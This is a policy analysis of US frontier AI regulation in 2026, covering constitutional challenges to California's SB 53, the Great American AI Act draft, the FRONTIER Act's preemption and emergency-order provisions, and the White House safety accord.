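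Andreessen Horowitz has promoted this doctrine as a reason for states to stay out of AI development. Roughly, the firm argues that because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, a state that regulates how companies build models regulates them for the whole country. In the firm's account, the costs fall on developers and users in all 50 states, while the state that passed the law can count only the benefits to its own residents. The firm concludes that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. Trump makes a shorter version of the argument in his order, complaining that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

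The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, whose farmers would have to change their barns or stop selling to California. The pork producers who sued admitted that the law did not favor California farmers, but argued that it was invalid because, in practice, it controlled farming in other states.

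All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. Many state laws have such effects, and a company that sells in several states normally has to follow the rules of each. The justices disagreed about the balancing test. Some thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, but six kept the test in some form. California won 5 to 4, and the dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was too great.

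A challenger could therefore still use the balancing test against SB 53, but would probably lose. The law applies to any large frontier developer, so it does not favor California companies. They in fact carry most of the burden, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. The burden is also lighter than in the pork case, where farmers had to rebuild barns. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow documents of a kind they were already writing.

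On the other side, California can cite its residents' interest in avoiding a mass-casualty attack or a billion-dollar disaster. A challenger would answer that such catastrophes are speculative and that nobody has shown SB 53 prevents them. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but judges usually let legislatures act on a reasonable fear without proof. The producers also argued that the law they challenged could not be shown to protect anyone's health, and they still lost.

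SB 53's weakest provision under this doctrine may be the requirement that companies send California summaries of risk from models they use only internally. If a Texas developer let only its staff in Texas use such a model, the model would have no customers in California. The state would have to rely on the danger that the model could escape or help cause harm in California. A court could strike down that application of the law and leave the rest in force.

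The argument would be stronger against a rule that could keep a product off the market nationwide, such as the original RAISE Act's ban on risky models. The evaluations proposed in Massachusetts are an intermediate case, since they could be expensive but could not stop a release.

The other ground named in Trump's order, conflict with existing federal regulations, is weak against SB 53 because no federal regulation specifies what frontier developers must publish about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply with the California law without breaking a federal rule.

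As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, perhaps partly because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January. The largest developers also have little reason to challenge laws that cost them little and that several of them have endorsed. xAI has been the most willing to sue, challenging California's training data law, Colorado's discrimination law and Minnesota's nudification ban, but it has not challenged SB 53. Its appeal over the training data law, which concerns compelled speech and trade secrets, will probably be a better guide than the Colorado case to how a challenge to SB 53 would fare.

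## Federal standards proposed in 2026

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws without imposing any federal duties on frontier developers. In 2026, members of Congress began to include such duties in their proposals. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that displacing state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The table compares the main proposals by the duties they would impose on developers and how much state law they would displace.

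| Proposal | What developers would have to do | State law displaced |
|---|---|---|
| White House legislative framework, March 20 | Follow a light-touch national standard | Existing and future state AI laws, including rules on AI development |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 4 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report incidents, hire licensed auditors twice a year | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
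| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 23 | Similar duties in three tiers, and obey federal emergency orders | State duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| White House accord, September 29 | Voluntarily set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 19 | Meet a federal minimum | None that is stricter than the minimum |

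The White House framework is a four-page set of recommendations, so Congress would still have to write the law. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The SAFE AI Act, which appeared on the same day as Trahan's revision, is only an outline, and nobody can tell how much state law it would displace until it has statutory wording.

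### What the June draft would require

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, with two more members from each party. Besides frontier models, the draft deals with schools, research and layoffs. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) told clients that the frontier requirements would not apply to most companies that merely use AI.

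The main duties follow the state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in a comparison of the texts. Large frontier developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, and frontier developers would publish a report with each new model. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) departs from the state laws in several details, some stricter and some weaker:

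- Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to model weights, any loss of control of a model and any failure of its risk protections, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 requires death or injury in the first two cases.
- A model that deceives its own developer is not on the list of reportable incidents, although it is in all three states.
- Frontier developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue would have no duties. The states at least make them publish a basic report.
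- The ban on false statements would cover only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate, and only in transparency reports.
- The government would set up a channel for reports about the risks of internal use, but the draft does not clearly oblige anyone to file them.

The draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day a violation continues as a new one. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be more lenient than New York and Illinois, where fines for later violations can reach $3 million. But the federal fine could be far larger for a continuing violation. A developer that went 30 days without a framework could owe up to $30 million, while a state court might treat the whole lapse as one violation. State attorneys general would lose their own states' rules, but they could opt in to receive the reports and sue under the federal rules.

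Illinois auditors check whether a developer kept its promises. Under the June draft, auditors licensed by CAISI would also judge whether those promises were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. At a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The verdict depends on a probability that no one currently knows how to measure well.

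It is also unclear what would happen after a bad audit. Bullock points out that CAISI could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but that the developer might not have to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. The public might not learn the results either, because the draft would exempt audit reports from public records requests and would not make developers publish them, whereas Illinois requires a public summary.

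The draft would give the Commerce Department broad power to write rules, including on the "minimum quality" of what developers publish. Such rules could fix vague frameworks, which California cannot do without a new law. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

### Sunset clauses and the missing year

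Under the June draft's sunset clause, the ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The transparency duties, the audits and CAISI's new legal basis would expire at the same time. The clause protects states against a permanent ban and gives both parties a reason to revisit the subject, since each would lose something if the law lapsed.

The three-year periods would have been unequal in practice. If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, states would have lost the power to enforce their laws that day. CAISI would have had until June 30 to open its channel for incident reports, and developers would have had until January 1, 2028, to publish frameworks and hire auditors. During that first year, no American law would have required a developer to have a safety framework. Everything would have expired on January 1, 2030, so states would have given up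 three years of authority in return for two years of federal frameworks and about four rounds of audits.

Congress could easily close this gap by blocking state laws only once the matching federal duties begin. After the sunset, the state laws would probably become enforceable again, because preemption suspends a law without repealing it. But AI could change a lot in three years, and companies would by then have built their compliance programs around the federal rules.

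### Why the wording decides the scope

Preemption clauses that look alike can have very different effects. Of the three wordings Bullock compares, a ban on state laws "relating to" AI would be the broadest, because courts have read that phrase to cover any law that refers to the subject or has a connection to it. The federal law on spam email displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Under that wording, a judge mainly checks whether the text of the state law names the forbidden subject.

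No existing preemption law uses the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to place it between the other two and to ask what a state law does in practice. He cites National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), which predates the pork case about pens. Federal law barred states from adding rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because it effectively dictated how they handled the animals. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a rule about sales.

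A state could try to regulate AI training by writing its rule as one about selling the finished model. The June draft protects state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment and laws of general applicability, such as ordinary negligence and fraud law. But it defines development broadly, covering training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough.

The next table shows how the three wordings, and the later FRONTIER Act, would apply to four kinds of state law. These are predictions, since no court has interpreted any of the clauses.

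| State law | "Relating to" AI models | "Specifically regulating" development (June draft) | "Expressly regulates" development | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Main duties blocked, whistleblower protection kept |
| AB 2013, on training data | Blocked | Probably blocked | Uncertain | Probably kept |
| Child-safety chatbot law | Blocked | Depends on how a company can comply | Probably kept | Kept |
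| Future state licensing law | Blocked | Probably blocked | Depends on its text | Blocked if about catastrophic risk |

SB 53 is the state law that the June draft would most clearly preempt. The safety framework it requires describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which falls under the draft's definition of development. California might be able to keep a few provisions, such as the reporting of accidents with models already on sale, because those accidents happen after deployment.

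It is harder to tell whether the draft would displace AB 2013, which makes developers post a summary of their training data. California could argue that the duty arises when a company makes a model available, and that a company can comply without changing how it trains anything. Bullock still thinks the draft would almost certainly displace the law. He is probably right, since the summary describes only work done before release.

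Whether a state chatbot law survives would depend on what companies must do to comply. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, the law regulates deployment and survives. If the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a court could treat the law as regulating development. Bullock considers the outcome for Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act uncertain for this reason. He thinks a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly not survive.

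Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the draft, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it would preserve the ability of states and parents to protect children. But the preemption section has no exception for children, so it would preserve a child safety law only if the law fit one of the general exceptions.

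The draft's broad definition of development matters most for laws that do not exist yet, such as a licensing law. The draft would plainly block a state from requiring a permit before training. A state might instead require a permit to offer a model to the public and call that a rule about deployment. But if officials granted the permit based on safety tests before release, the rule would govern a decision that the draft counts as development, and the slaughterhouse case suggests that a court would disregard the label.

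### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, with the same four colleagues. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a piece of the June framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the sections on schools, research and layoffs, and divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers:

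- Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer would also publish a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and register with the Commerce Department. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
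- A very large frontier developer would also have a licensed organization judge at least every six months whether its protections were adequate. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

The bill takes the strictest version of several state duties. Its 72-hour deadline comes from New York and Illinois, and its annual audit closely follows the Illinois text. It again makes deception by a model a reportable incident, along with any theft of weights or loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured. It would allow fines against small frontier developers, which no state does. Summaries of the audits and adequacy assessments would be public, as would redacted copies of the reports.

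The bill also has a weakness that the state laws do not. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, internal use or public release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

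This section appears to be a response to the Fable 5 shutdown. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would have to tell Congress within three days. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

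A company in Anthropic's position might still get little help. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and skip the notice if the danger seemed too urgent. Courts could not review the order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered all of it. Officials could also avoid the section by giving a different reason, such as preventing military use by a foreign country.

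The bill also has a gap for less urgent risks. If a licensed assessor found a company's protections inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophe, the company would have to describe what it planned to do, but the bill does not clearly require anything more.

### One-for-one preemption

Under one-for-one preemption, Congress overrides state law only on subjects where it sets a federal rule. Bullock calls this a very reasonable compromise and faults the June draft for going further. For instance, the draft would have blocked AB 2013 without creating a federal requirement to summarize training data.

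The FRONTIER Act would block state duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. It would impose federal duties in all three. The bill expressly protects state laws on children, government use of AI, and what users and deployers do with AI systems.

The bill's preemption of incident-reporting laws covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. It might therefore block a state law requiring developers to report suicides by adult chatbot users, even though the bill creates no federal requirement to report them. The bill would also displace the independent evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, Trahan's state.

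The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the meaning of "new" is also uncertain. A court could read it to cover any duty beyond the federal ones, which would preempt SB 53's main requirements, or only duties that states add after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 in force. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them favors the broader reading, but the sponsors could clarify this with a short amendment.

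The clause might also leave states free to pass some of the most demanding rules, such as a flat ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models (as in the original RAISE Act) or a law that makes developers pay for catastrophic harm. Neither is a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. A company would argue that such laws conflict with the federal system as a whole, and a court might agree, but the text does not clearly settle the question. The bill would preempt a state approval system for catastrophic risk, because it lists approvals as part of the audit subject.

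Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, so its narrower ban on state rules would last until Congress changed it. That makes the one-way thresholds a more serious problem. The bill also repeats the June draft's timing gap, because the ban has no delayed start but frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until a year after enactment.

### Objections and support

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Trahan had faced significant pushback over the preemption clause before the draft's release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

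Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the federal framework did not justify preempting states' power to pass their own safeguards (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption*, 2026). State legislators, hundreds of whom had opposed the 2025 moratorium, have the most direct stake in that argument because a three-year ban would have stopped them from adding to their laws.

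Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The headline overstates the draft's reach, because ordinary consumer protection laws that apply to every business would have stayed in force. Unions might like one provision, which would require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

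Some safety groups viewed the revised FRONTIER Act more favorably, and Capitol Releases carries statements from three supporters. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, praised the narrower preemption and the audits but asked for more changes. The policy researcher Anton Leicht thought the bill "actually worth going for". Their response supports Bullock's prediction that many safety advocates would accept preemption if it were narrow and came with strong federal duties.

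### Whether supporters of a federal standard backed one

In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were urging the federal government to block state rules. The FRONTIER Act would replace three similar state laws with one federal law and stop Massachusetts from adding a fourth. Companies that mainly wanted uniform rules should have welcomed it, though any that mainly wanted light rules had reasons to resist it.

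Obernolte is the clearest example of someone who accepted the trade. He supported the 2025 moratorium, which placed no requirements on developers, and a year later sponsored two bills with audits and fines. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, but the two House proposals are much stricter than the light-touch law his advisers recommended.

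*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) states that "industry stakeholders" and safety organizations endorsed the FRONTIER Act. It does not name the industry stakeholders, so it cannot show which developers were willing to accept the bill's duties. Companies' requests elsewhere give some idea of their interests but are not endorsements of the bill.

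The bill would give OpenAI much of what it now asks for. Its main duties for large frontier developers are the three core duties Chris Lehane called for: a published framework, incident reports and independent audits. But OpenAI would also face adequacy assessments twice a year, and it opposed frequent outside assessments in Massachusetts. Lehane wanted federal experts to conduct the most technical reviews, while the bill would leave them to licensed private organizations. The bill also lacks the liability protection that OpenAI sought in March 2025. It would shield the licensed assessors from most lawsuits, but not the developers they assess.

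Anthropic said in June that only a "rigorous" federal law should displace state laws. The FRONTIER Act arguably meets that standard, but it would displace the Massachusetts evaluations Anthropic campaigned for, which would take place at least every 120 days. Like the bill, the company's leaked October draft would let the government stop a model only when disaster was imminent, and would have developers hire their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would also have the government license evaluators, who could lose their licenses.

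For Google, which also opposed the Massachusetts rules, the bill would replace evaluations in one state with somewhat less frequent ones nationwide. Meta would have particular difficulty complying with emergency orders if it released a model's weights, because an order would normally cover modified versions of the model and Meta could not recall copies others had downloaded.

Microsoft and Meta made the 2025 moratorium a priority, but it imposed no duties on companies, so their support for it doesn't show whether either would accept audits in exchange for uniform rules. Both House bills divide authority roughly as Andreessen Horowitz has proposed, with Congress regulating how companies build models and states punishing harmful uses. But Leading the Future, which the firm's founders help fund, wants light regulation.

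Industry groups opposed the June draft even though it would have banned state laws on AI development for three years. They apparently thought the federal duties that came with the ban were too burdensome, which suggests that uniform rules were not enough for at least some of them.

### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the administration turned to voluntary promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

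The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. This sequence makes some practical sense because a company needs time to find an auditor, but the first auditors may have few standards to apply. The accord would nominally bring outside auditors to these companies a year before Illinois does. However, Illinois can fine a company that fails to hire an auditor, and its law specifies what the auditor must examine and what the company must publish.

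The accord displaces no state law, because it is a voluntary agreement and not a federal statute or regulation. It could weaken the case for a binding federal standard if members of Congress decide that the companies have already agreed to enough. It could also strengthen that case, because companies that have voluntarily hired auditors would struggle to argue that a legal duty to hire them is unworkable.

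### What Democratic control changes

Republicans controlled the House when the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced, and the bill made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees the same day. On September 16, after the Hugging Face attack, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members wrote to House leaders to demand urgent action on AI bills. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

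Trahan published her revision on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses. It would turn the federal ceiling into a floor, letting Illinois keep its own audit rules and Massachusetts require evaluations. The change would meet the main objection of state legislators and safety groups but remove what Republicans gained from the compromise. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists avoiding a patchwork of state regulations among the aims of the July bill, but a floor would reduce the differences between states only where states chose not to go further.

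From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so a broad ban on state laws has little chance unless their leaders agree to it. A federal standard that bars stricter state rules would also need Democratic votes. Democrats cannot pass a strict federal law alone either, even one that lets states go further, because it would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If neither side compromises, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1 with no federal law to preempt them.

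Democrats will be able to investigate without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI in the new Congress. A committee could ask OpenAI for the loss-of-control records that California has struggled to get, or ask the six companies in the accord what their new auditors are allowed to see.
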